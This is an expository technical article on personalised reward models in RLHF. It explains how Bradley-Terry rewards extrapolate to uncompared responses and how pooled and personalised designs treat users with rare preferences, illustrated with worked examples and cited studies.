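# Minority users in personalised reward models: how Bradley-Terry rewards extrapolate and when outputs degenerate

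## How a model learns one user's preferences from pairwise choices

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how much people like the response. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to adjust the language model or to pick among its answers. Adjusting the language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models give a response the same score whoever is asking. A personalised reward model also takes the user's identity or history as input, so the same response can score high for one person and low for another.

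*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) simulates users with opposing preferences using TL;DR, a public dataset of Reddit posts in which each post comes with two summaries and the ID of the worker who compared them. Li and colleagues kept the ten workers with the most comparisons and replaced their real choices with a rule that seven always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter. A human reader would probably assume that the three want brevity within reason, but the data contain no such limit, so a reward model trained on these choices may give a high reward even to a summary of one sentence or one word. The language model that Li and colleagues trained ended up returning empty summaries to all three workers who preferred shorter ones.

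Real preferences are less absolute, but people do disagree about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) re-analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, using 29,347 responses from 21 language models that 1,396 participants had rated. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length went with an average of 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. The weight participants gave to length varied. After adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, these figures imply that about 9% of participants have a negative weight, meaning that extra length lowers their rating when other features stay the same. That percentage is not a direct count, and it relies on the 0.17, which comes from a particular statistical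 model and which a second estimator with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm. Participants' written comments also show disagreement. Keyword rules found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, and a check against a human coder suggested that the rules miss most such requests.

### From choices to scores

Each training example contains a prompt, the response a user chose and the response the user rejected. Developers collect comparisons because they are easier to give than grades. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is better.

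Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that the probability of choosing y over another response y' depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y over y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

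The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose that for one user the short summary has a reward of 2 and the long one has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that this user will choose the short summary about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Nobody observes the rewards themselves. Training starts from the recorded choices and searches for the rewards that make those choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

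loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the rewards above, a comparison adds 0.31 to the total if the user chose the short summary and 1.31 if they chose the long one. Each training step widens the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, by more where the model had the order wrong than where it had it right. This is logistic regression on reward differences. Zhao treats the model as a local approximation, since real choices also reflect tiredness, unclear instructions and ambiguity.

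If a user picks the short summary 73% of the time, a gap of 1 minimises the loss. No finite gap is best for a user who picks it every time, because widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further. Li and colleagues make this point about their three workers, for whom the formula can reach a probability of 1 only with an infinite difference. In practice, training stops at some point or a penalty on large parameters limits the size of the scores, so the fitted gap depends on the stopping point or the penalty as well as on the user's taste.

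### Scores without a zero

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to both rewards therefore changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss. Zhao proves by subtraction that any quantity that depends only on the prompt can be added to the reward without changing any predicted preference. In a personalised model, the added quantity can also differ between users.

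*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the ambiguity with two prompts. On the first, the model gives the chosen response a score of 101 and the rejected response 100. On the second, the scores are 1 and 0. The model orders both pairs correctly, so it gets a perfect mark on the usual test, which is the share of held-out pairs in the right order. But if each chosen response is compared with both rejected responses, only three of the four comparisons are correct, because the response rejected on the first prompt scores far higher than the one chosen on the second.

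Xu and colleagues' training method, PerSPL, uses a threshold to label single responses as liked or disliked. To make scores comparable across prompts, they add a penalty that pulls the average of each pair's two scores towards zero. Applied fully to the example, it turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty cannot recover how good the responses were. The better of two useless summaries can end up with a positive score, because the penalty pulls their average towards zero just as it does for two excellent ones.

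Developers cannot tell from a reward of 5, 0 or −3 alone whether a response is acceptable. A user who picks the shorter of two summaries may think both are fine or both are poor, and the recorded choice is the same in either case. To find out which, developers need a different kind of data, such as ratings or thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

### One score for everyone or one for each user

A pooled reward model trains on everyone's choices without distinguishing who made them. Li and colleagues prove that if such a model is flexible enough to fit the training data exactly, its predicted probability for each training pair equals the share of people who chose that way. If the ten simulated workers all compared the same two summaries, the model would give the longer one a 0.7 probability of being chosen, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.85. The prediction would be off by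 0.3 for the seven workers who always choose the longer summary and by 0.7 for the three who never do. The minority's error grows with the size of the majority, and would reach 0.9 if the split were nine to one.

A pooled model can serve people badly even when their preferences are almost evenly split. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a subjective question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. If the system knows who the user is and has their preferences right, choosing the answer for that user can only match or improve the average result.

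The change to the data is small: each comparison also carries an anonymous label for the person who made it. With x for the prompt and u for the user, the formula becomes

P(y over y' | x, u) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y', u))

and the loss keeps its form. The amount of evidence behind each score changes a great deal. A pooled model can use all the comparisons to estimate one reward function, whereas a personalised model has to work out what each user wants from that user's own short history. In PRISM the median participant held six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about a given feature from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of about 0.02. Newcomers are harder still, since the model has to adapt to people who contributed nothing to its original training. Dong, Hu and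 colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, test that situation with between 30 and 300 comparisons per new user. Personalised models cope by borrowing from other users' choices, and their designs differ mainly in how they do it.

### From scores to responses

A reward model writes nothing itself. Its scores, or the comparisons behind them, affect what a user receives in one of the following ways.

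- **Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty** changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, which is the language model before this training. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small β lets the reward dominate.
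- **Best-of-n** leaves the language model alone. The system samples n responses and returns the one with the highest reward.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit: up to a constant for each prompt, it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability under the reference policy. Li and colleagues used a personalised version of DPO for their ten workers.

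The lack of a fixed zero does not affect how these procedures rank responses. Adding a constant to all n scores does not change which response wins best-of-n. Under the KL penalty, the constant disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and in DPO it cancels in the subtraction. However, none of these procedures includes a step for rejecting every candidate. Best-of-n returns a winner even when all n responses are failures, and the winner's score may be no different from that of a good answer.

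### What "minority" means

Writers on personalised reward models use "minority" to mean people with rare preferences, people with few recorded choices, or members of a demographic group. These three groups overlap less than one might expect.

Dong and colleagues define users with rare preferences as those whose own choices match the majority's less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In Personal-LLM, a synthetic dataset with eight simulated users, the match rate ranges from 33% to 93%. Among the five most active real annotators in TL;DR, it ranges from 81% to 87%, so none of them qualifies as a minority, and the sharp split in Li and colleagues' experiment comes entirely from the rule they imposed. The 50% threshold is also strict, since a user who shares the majority's taste for accuracy and differs only on length could easily land above it. In *PAFO*, a study of fairness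 between users of personalised reward models, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) treat rarity as a matter of degree, based on how much support a user's pattern of preferences has in the training data. They add that datasets do not label this quantity and that it need not follow demographic lines.

Having few recorded choices is a separate problem from having rare preferences. A newcomer with five comparisons may have ordinary tastes, while the three workers who preferred brevity in Li and colleagues' experiment were among the ten most prolific annotators in the dataset. The two problems tend to occur together, because a rare preference has fewer comparisons in total even if each person who holds it supplies as many as anyone else.

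Dong and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that standard RLHF leans towards the views of western, democratic, postgraduate-educated people. But a person's demographic group can be a poor guide to which of two responses they will choose. When Chen and colleagues added demographic information and measures of experience with language models to a pooled model of the PRISM ratings, its accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by 0.55 percentage points. From here on, "minority user" means someone whose pattern of preferences is rare in the training data, regardless of how many choices they have made or which group they belong to.

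## How Bradley-Terry predicts choices that nobody made

A user can compare only a tiny share of the responses a language model could write for them. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a score for every response the model generates, so most of the scores they use are for responses the user has never judged. Those scores come from a rule built into the Bradley-Terry model.

### Log-odds add

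The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite choice, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Write p(i, j) for the probability that a user chooses response i over response j. Under Bradley-Terry, the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, equals the reward difference:

log( p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j)) ) = r(i) − r(j)

Subtracting and adding back the reward of a third response k gives

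r(i) − r(j) = [r(i) − r(k)] + [r(k) − r(j)]

so the log-odds of i over j are the log-odds of i over k plus those of k over j. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. If a user chooses i over k at 4 to 1 and k over j at 4 to 1, the predicted odds of i over j are 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%, even if the user has never seen i and j side by side. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, prove that two of the probabilities fix the third in a wider class of models, where the probability of a choice rises with the score difference and depends on nothing else. The simple sum of log-odds is specific to Bradley-Terry.

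The rule needs a chain of comparisons between the two responses, and the results along the chain matter too. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows how for sports teams, where games are the comparisons. If one chain of wins leads from i to j and another leads back from j to i, the best-fitting probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If wins lead from i to j but never back, that probability is 1. If no chain of wins leads either way, any value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. This can happen even when the two teams share an opponent. If i and j have both won every game against k, the fit puts both infinitely far above k, and the results don't determine which of them is better.

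Responses from a language model rarely form such chains. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of competing models. Those data cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in just one comparison. A reward model therefore links responses through reward features, which are numerical properties, such as length, that every response has. In the simplest version, the reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a user's weight for it, and the log-odds of a choice are the same weighted sum applied to the differences between the two responses' features. A weight on length learned from answers of 200 and 300 words therefore also applies to answers of 100 or 1,000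 words.

### Small errors near certainty

Training never reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, and the rule passes any error on to the pairs that nobody compared. Xu and Kankanhalli calculate how quickly p(i, j) changes when p(i, k) changes and p(k, j) stays the same:

∂p(i, j)/∂p(i, k) = p(k, j)(1 − p(k, j)) / (p(i, k) + p(k, j) − 2p(i, k)p(k, j) − 1)²

The same quantity has a form that is easier to interpret:

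p(i, j)(1 − p(i, j)) / [p(i, k)(1 − p(i, k))]

The denominator approaches zero as p(i, k) approaches 0 or 1. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, so a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in reward. For the fraction to be large, p(i, j) must also stay away from 0 and 1, so the preference between k and j must offset the one between i and k. The dangerous case is therefore when i and j both beat k almost every time. Each reward gap is large and poorly measured, and the prediction for i against j depends on the difference between the two gaps. If the user is indifferent between k and j, the sensitivity is exactly 1 and errors do not grow. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that, for any number M, some pair of probabilities makes p(i, j) change more than M times as fast as p(i, k), so the sensitivity has no upper limit.

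In their example, the training data give a probability of 0.99 for preferring i to k and 0.02 for preferring k to j. For a user who dislikes long answers, i could be a short answer, j a medium one and k a long one. Two reward models train on these data, and because of randomness or different settings, one learns 0.9999 for i over k and the other learns 0.9801, each 1% away from 0.99. Both learn 0.02 for k over j, which is odds of 1 to 49. Each model's odds of i over j are its odds of i over k multiplied by its odds of k over j. The odds of i over k are 9,999 to 1 in the first model and about 49 to 1 in the second, so the odds of i over j are about 204 to 1 in the first and almost exactly 1 to 1 in the second. The first model predicts that the user will choose the short answer over the medium one with probability 0.995, and the second predicts 0.50.

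The paper's text gives the larger figure as 0.96, and as 0.95 in a later passage with the same inputs, but neither value follows from its formula. The slides by Xu and Kankanhalli give 0.9951, which matches the formula. The correction slightly widens the gap between the two models.

The usual accuracy test would not detect this difference, since both models rank the short and medium answers above the long one. How often the problem arises depends on how many strong preferences a reward model predicts. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on 8,552 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations released by Anthropic. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the human-preferred response a probability of at least 0.99 in 21% of pairs, and gave the human-rejected response a probability above 0.95 in another 14%. A smaller model from OpenAssistant reached 0.99 in only 2% of pairs.

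The order flips in one constructed case. A user asks about poisons, and the assistant replies by asking why they want to know. Under the Nvidia model, adding a sentence of reluctance to this reply lowers its probability of beating a detailed harmful answer from 0.9993 to 0.9820, and its probability of beating a brief answer that hints at poisonous herbs from 0.95 to 0.44. The two versions of the reply differ by about 3.3 in reward, but the probability of beating the detailed answer changes little because both versions are almost certain to beat it.

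A language model is not a Bradley-Terry model, so Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained language models show the same instability. They used DPO to train Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In one set of runs, 99% of the samples comparing dogs with cats favoured dogs. The share favouring cats over birds varied across runs from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and no sample compared dogs with birds. They repeated this for all six orderings of the animals with three random seeds each, then asked each trained model 200 times to choose between the two animals that its training samples never compared.

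Comparatively small changes in the training data shifted the answers on the missing pair from nearly always one animal to nearly always the other. Zephyr-7B-alpha, another open model, behaved similarly. When Xu and Kankanhalli replaced the 99% preference with an even split, Llama's answers on the missing pair changed roughly in proportion to the changes in the data.

The results only partly match the theory. If a Bradley-Terry model reproduced the training data exactly, the probability of dogs over birds would rise from 0 to 84% as the share favouring cats over birds rose from 0 to 5%. The sensitivity of that probability to the share would exceed 1 only when the share was below about 9%. Xu and Kankanhalli report that some of the large changes fell outside the predicted region. They suggest that the language model's existing biases and optimisation difficulties may be responsible, but leave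 both explanations for later work. The experiment supports the claim that strong preferences destabilise unseen choices, but does not show that the formula can locate the jumps in a trained language model.

Collecting longer rankings may reduce the problem. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings of several responses, and Xu and Kankanhalli prove that highly sensitive combinations of probabilities take up less of the possible range when each ranking contains three or more responses. For a sensitivity above 10, their formulas give at most 0.17% of the range, compared with 0.32% for pairs. But this result concerns the probability of a whole ranking, and their experiments used only pairs. Plackett-Luce still gives each response one score, so pairwise log-odds still add. Longer rankings also cost more to collect.

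Sun and colleagues recommend changing the data in a different way, by comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. In their error bound, the error in a reward difference grows with 1/(p(1 − p)), so an error of 0.01 in the probability p becomes a reward error of about 0.04 when p is 0.5 and about 1 when p is 0.99. For general-purpose systems, Xu and Kankanhalli suggest weakening strong preferences inside the model instead, but doing this in a personalised model would misrepresent a minority user whose preference really is strong.

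### When a user always makes the same choice

No finite reward gap is best for users who always choose the same way, such as the three simulated workers in Li and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a real user picks the shorter answer in 30 comparisons, each between two answers that differ by 100 words. The reward model has a single user weight w, the reward for an extra 100 words. It gives each recorded choice a probability of σ(−w), so the total loss is

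30 × log(1 + e^w)

The loss falls from 9.4 at w = −1 to 1.5 at w = −3 and 0.2 at w = −5, and the likelihood of the recorded choices keeps rising as w goes to minus infinity.

Statisticians call this complete separation, meaning that some setting of the weights scores the chosen answer strictly higher in every recorded comparison. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) restates Albert and Anderson's 1984 result that logistic regression has an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated, either completely or with some ties. In the length example, one contrary choice makes the estimate finite. If the user picks the longer answer once in the 30 comparisons, the best weight is −log 29, or about −3.4.

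A contrary choice gives less protection when the model has many features. If the model has at least as many adjustable weights for a user as that user has comparisons, and no comparison's feature differences are a weighted sum of the others', some set of weights will fit every choice, even if the user chose at random. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) describes a similar problem in DPO, where datasets often contain one label for each pair and the language model has billions of parameters. The penalty strength β can slow the growth of the reward gap, but the gap still tends to infinity.

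A common way to keep w finite is a ridge penalty, which adds λw² to the loss. These are the results for the same 30 choices under different values of λ:

| Penalty λ | Fitted weight per 100 words | Predicted probability of choosing an answer 100 words shorter | Predicted probability of choosing an answer 20 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 87% | 59% |
| 0.1 | −3.7 | 98% | 68% |
| 0.01 | −5.6 | 99.6% | 75% |

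The user's choices make the weight negative, and its size depends largely on the developer's λ and partly on the number of choices. With λ at 1, five unanimous choices give a weight of −0.8 instead of −1.9, so an active user seems to have a stronger preference than an occasional user with identical tastes.

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) describes a method that gives each side of every pair δ imaginary wins and δ imaginary losses. After one real win, the estimated probability of winning again is (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), so the analyst can choose that probability and solve for δ. For example, choosing 99% gives δ = 1/98. Developers can also choose the penalty by checking which value best predicts held-out comparisons, but Glickman warns that very small or highly separated datasets may contain too little information for a stable choice.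 A user with 30 unanimous comparisons has that kind of data. If developers use one penalty for all users, most of the held-out comparisons used to choose it come from the majority.

Without a penalty, the strength of the preference depends on when training stops. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on separated data, the direction of the weights converges very slowly to the one that leaves the widest margin around the closest comparisons, while the weights keep growing in size. In the length example, the size grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long makes the weight about 2.3 more negative.

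With several features, even the direction of the weight vector can be partly arbitrary. If the shorter answers were also written more plainly, a weight on length, a weight on plainness or a mixture of the two could explain all 30 choices. Gradient descent would converge towards a mixture because it gives the widest margin, although the user may care about only one of the two features.

More detailed feedback can show how strong a preference is, which a simple choice between two responses does not. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the standard loss sets a target probability of 1 for every chosen response, even one the user barely preferred. It proposes using finer ratings, or other information about the size of the difference, to set a lower target when the preference is slight.

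### When the Bradley-Terry assumption is false

People's choices may not follow Bradley-Terry's rule that log-odds add. If a user chooses a short answer over a medium one 80% of the time, and the medium answer over a long one 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they will choose the short answer over the long one 94% of the time. The true figure might be 60%, because the user can see what the short answer leaves out when it is next to the long one.

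Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some reward function can reproduce the true probabilities, the best fit matches them on the pairs that people compared. If none can, training finds the closest approximation, which depends on the pairs that developers collected.

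Suppose the data for this user compare short with medium and medium with long, but never short with long. The model can fit both 80% figures exactly, and it will then predict 94% for the missing pair. That pair has zero weight in the training loss, so the error of 34 percentage points adds nothing to the loss. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit is 64% for short over medium, 64% for medium over long and 76% for short over long. The model is now wrong about every pair, but comparing its predictions with the data reveals the errors.

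More comparisons of the same kind do not fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that no reward function could reproduce and trained on up to 131,072 comparisons. The learned rewards approached the approximation that the theory predicts, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the Bradley-Terry assumption held.

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees that the assumption holds. Developers draw the chosen response from one source and the rejected response independently from another. Bradley-Terry then fits exactly, and the reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the response is under the first source than under the second. Developers break this independence when they create the chosen response by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues treat strong departures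 from independence as a warning that the model may not fit.

Even when the assumption is correct, the training comparisons may not cover the responses in a test. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure called connectivity, which is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons but still disagree on the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, which contains general instructions and responses. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety and had low connectivity to this test, reached accuracies of 74% and 75%. The model trained on SHP, which had higher connectivity, reached 78% despite smaller reward gaps. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences between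 the datasets, and the test labels came from another reward model instead of people.

### Preferences that go in circles

The user who prefers short answers to medium ones, and medium ones to long ones, still has a consistent ranking, even though their log-odds do not add. Intransitive preferences allow no such ranking. For example, a user might choose answer A over B because it is shorter, B over C for its tone, and C over A because A omits an important fact. To represent these choices, a reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no reward model with a single score per response can capture such a cycle perfectly.

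Suppose the user makes each of these choices 70% of the time. If the data never compare A with C, Bradley-Terry predicts that the user will choose A over C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for a user with no preference. Xu and Kankanhalli exclude intransitive preferences from their results. The sensitivity formula still describes what a Bradley-Terry model will predict, since it follows from giving each response one score. However, accurate estimates of p(i, k) and p(k, j) are no longer a reliable guide to the user's choice between i and j.

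Some models allow for cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits one item's advantage over another into a part from a consistent ranking and a part from local cycles. Telling the two apart for A, B and C requires evidence about all three pairs, which a user's short history is unlikely to contain.

Personalisation removes one source of cycles, because a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members do. Suppose one user ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. A pooled reward model trained equally on all these choices would give the three answers the same reward, while a personalised model could reproduce each user's ranking.

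## How a personalised model infers a minority user's reward from other users

Most users supply too few choices to reveal their own ranking, so a personalised model infers the rest from other users' choices. The effect on a minority user depends on which parts of the model all users share and on who supplied the training data.

### What a pooled model does with disagreement

A pooled model uses the same parameters for every user. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training on many people's choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

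Suppose ten users compare a short, a medium and a long answer. From best to worst, six users rank them long, medium, short, and the other four rank them medium, short, long. The long answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count, or average win rate, is 0.6. The medium answer wins 40% of its comparisons with long and all of its comparisons with short, so its Borda count is 0.7. The short answer's is 0.2. If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, the pooled model gives the medium answer a reward about 0.3 higher than the long one. It therefore predicts that 58% of users will choose medium over long, when only 40% do.

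*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the rewards follow the order of the Borda counts. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data. For example, the medium answer's predicted rates are 58% against long and 82% against short, which average 70%, the same as the true rates of 40% and 100%. A higher reward always brings a higher average predicted win rate, so the rewards rank responses by their average win rate in the data, which is also the Borda order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every response any score, so a real reward model follows the rule only approximately.

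Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable. This helps the four users in the example, because their favourite is everyone else's second choice, but it does not help users whose favourite the others dislike. If three people in ten rank a one-sentence answer first and the other seven rank it last, its Borda count is 0.3, well below the average of 0.5.

The rule also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it is worth 1.2 units per user on average but wins only 20% of comparisons. They prove that no method can always recover the average value from anonymous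 comparisons, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result and illustrates it simply. If every user's rewards are made ten times larger and nine indifferent users are added for each original one, the average reward of each response stays the same, but the recorded choices move close to an even split.

The ranking also depends on how often developers sample each response. In the example with ten users, the medium answer comes first only if short answers make up more than a fifth of the candidates. With fewer short answers, the long answer comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

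One remedy keeps the pooled data but replaces each single score with a distribution of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. In their model, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores after training on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% on both sets combined. Developers can therefore treat a wide distribution as a sign that the labels conflict, but they cannot use it to work out which user wants which response, because the model never receives the user's identity.

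### What personalised designs share

P-RLHF, designed by Li and colleagues, learns an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that the language model receives in front of the prompt. All users share the language model. In one version they also share a small set of basic embeddings, and each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of these. A user who has given no feedback gets a generic embedding trained on everyone's comparisons. Once the shared parts are fixed, a new user's choices can change only that user's embedding or mixture weights.

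Variational preference learning (VPL; Poddar and colleagues, 2024) does not need to store anything for each user in advance. A shared network called an encoder takes a user's past comparisons and returns a probability distribution over a latent variable, a set of numbers that represents the user's taste. A second shared network takes the latent variable and a response and returns a reward. A new user's choices change only the latent variable, so the system can serve that user without further training. But the encoder was trained on other users' comparisons, and it may infer the wrong taste for someone whose choices follow a pattern absent from that data. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also describes posterior collapse, which can happen when each user has supplied few comparisons.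 The latent variable then carries almost no information about the user, and the model behaves like a single reward model fitted to all users together.

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues separates the shared and personal parts most cleanly. It uses the weighted sum of reward features from the previous section, and a shared language model learns the d features. Training fits these features and the training users' weights jointly to the recorded choices. For a new user, the system freezes the features and fits only the d weights by logistic regression. These weights can change how much length or formality counts if the model has learned such features, but they cannot add a feature that the model lacks.

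According to Barreto and colleagues, LoRe and PReF, two methods from the same year, use this architecture under other names. Barreto and colleagues allow any weights, including negative ones. Lee and colleagues describe a version in which the weights are positive and add up to one, so a user's weights can reduce the influence of a shared feature but not reverse it.

The number of features, d, must be large enough for the model to express how people differ. But if d is too large, Barreto and colleagues warn, the model may turn into a separate reward model for each training user, and a newcomer would gain little from the others' data.

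### More raters or more choices from each

Developers with a fixed budget can collect many comparisons from a few people or a few from many. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that bears on this choice. It limits the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss over the whole population, with losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For m raters who each supply n comparisons,

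gap ≤ (1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))]

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one user's comparisons, V_between measures how much the average loss differs from user to user, and g is ln(2/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Extra comparisons from the same users shrink only V_within/n, so as n grows, the bound levels off at a value that depends on V_between. Adding users shrinks the whole bound toward zero.

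Suppose both variances are 0.01 and δ is 5%. With 100 raters making 10 comparisons each, the bound is 0.043. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 people would lower it only to 0.042. Spreading the original 1,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters would lower it to 0.013. This version of the bound applies to a model fixed in advance. Barreto and colleagues also prove a version for the model that training selects. It adds a term for the model's complexity but depends on the numbers of raters and comparisons in the same way.

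The bound favours one comparison per rater, but a reward-feature model needs several comparisons from the same person to learn which tastes go together. With only one, almost any set of features can explain the choice, because the rater's weights can be freely adjusted to fit it.

The bound limits the average loss over all users, so it can hold even if the model fails for a minority. Failing completely on 1% of the population adds at most 0.01 to the average loss, which is less than the 0.013 in the example. Having more raters still makes it more likely that someone with a rare taste takes part. If 1% of people hold a taste, a random sample of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 1,000 almost always includes at least one.

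Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each feature with equal strength. A user always chose the response with the higher total after weighting the features by these likes and dislikes. Simulated users labelled the roughly 61,000 training pairs of UltraFeedback this way, and the researchers measured the model's accuracy on 500 others left out of training. The model did not receive the 13 features and had to learn its own.

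With 32 learned features and 10 choices from each new user, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of the new users' other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given the same 10 choices in their prompts. The reward-feature model adapted well with 30 choices and improved only slightly with more. Its accuracy also rose with the number of training raters, as the theory predicts. It also had an advantage over the pooled model in best-of-n with up to 40 candidate responses, where the simulated users preferred its pick more often as n grew.

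These users are much simpler than people, since they never waver and care about all 13 features equally. In a second test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, eight on one dataset and ten on another, and held one out at a time. They kept only examples where at least three of the stand-ins disagreed with the majority. After 50 choices, the reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. Each stand-in had learned from many people's pooled preferences, so the stand-ins probably disagree less than individual people would.

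### Tastes that the training users did not reveal

Suppose people's rewards depend on length and formality, and every training user gives the two equal weight. Their choices depend only on the sum of length and formality, so a model whose single feature is that sum fits the data perfectly. A new user likes formal answers and dislikes long ones. This user always chooses a short, formal answer over a long, casual one with the same sum. The model gives both answers the same reward whatever weight it fits, so collecting more choices from the new user does not help while the feature stays frozen.

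The newcomer's exact taste need not appear in the training data. Suppose some training users have a weight of 2 on length and 1 on formality, and others have a weight of 1 on both. Nobody dislikes length, but the two groups' choices are enough to separate the features. The newcomer's weights, −1 on length and 1 on formality, equal −2 times the first group's weights plus 3 times the second group's. A model that allows negative weights on the groups can represent this taste. The reconstruction is fragile because it doubles any error in the first group's rewards and triples any error in the second's.

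*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a formal condition on user diversity. The training users' weights must span every direction in feature space that could change which response is best for someone, but they need not span any others. Spanning a direction means that at least some users' rewards would change if the features changed along it. If no user's reward would change, the users' choices contain no evidence about that direction.

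Kang measures success by regret, the total reward a user loses over all rounds because the system ranks the wrong response first. If the diversity condition holds, a simple learner that refits the model after every choice keeps regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. These results assume that the reward-feature model is correct and that each user's best response beats the next best by some minimum margin.

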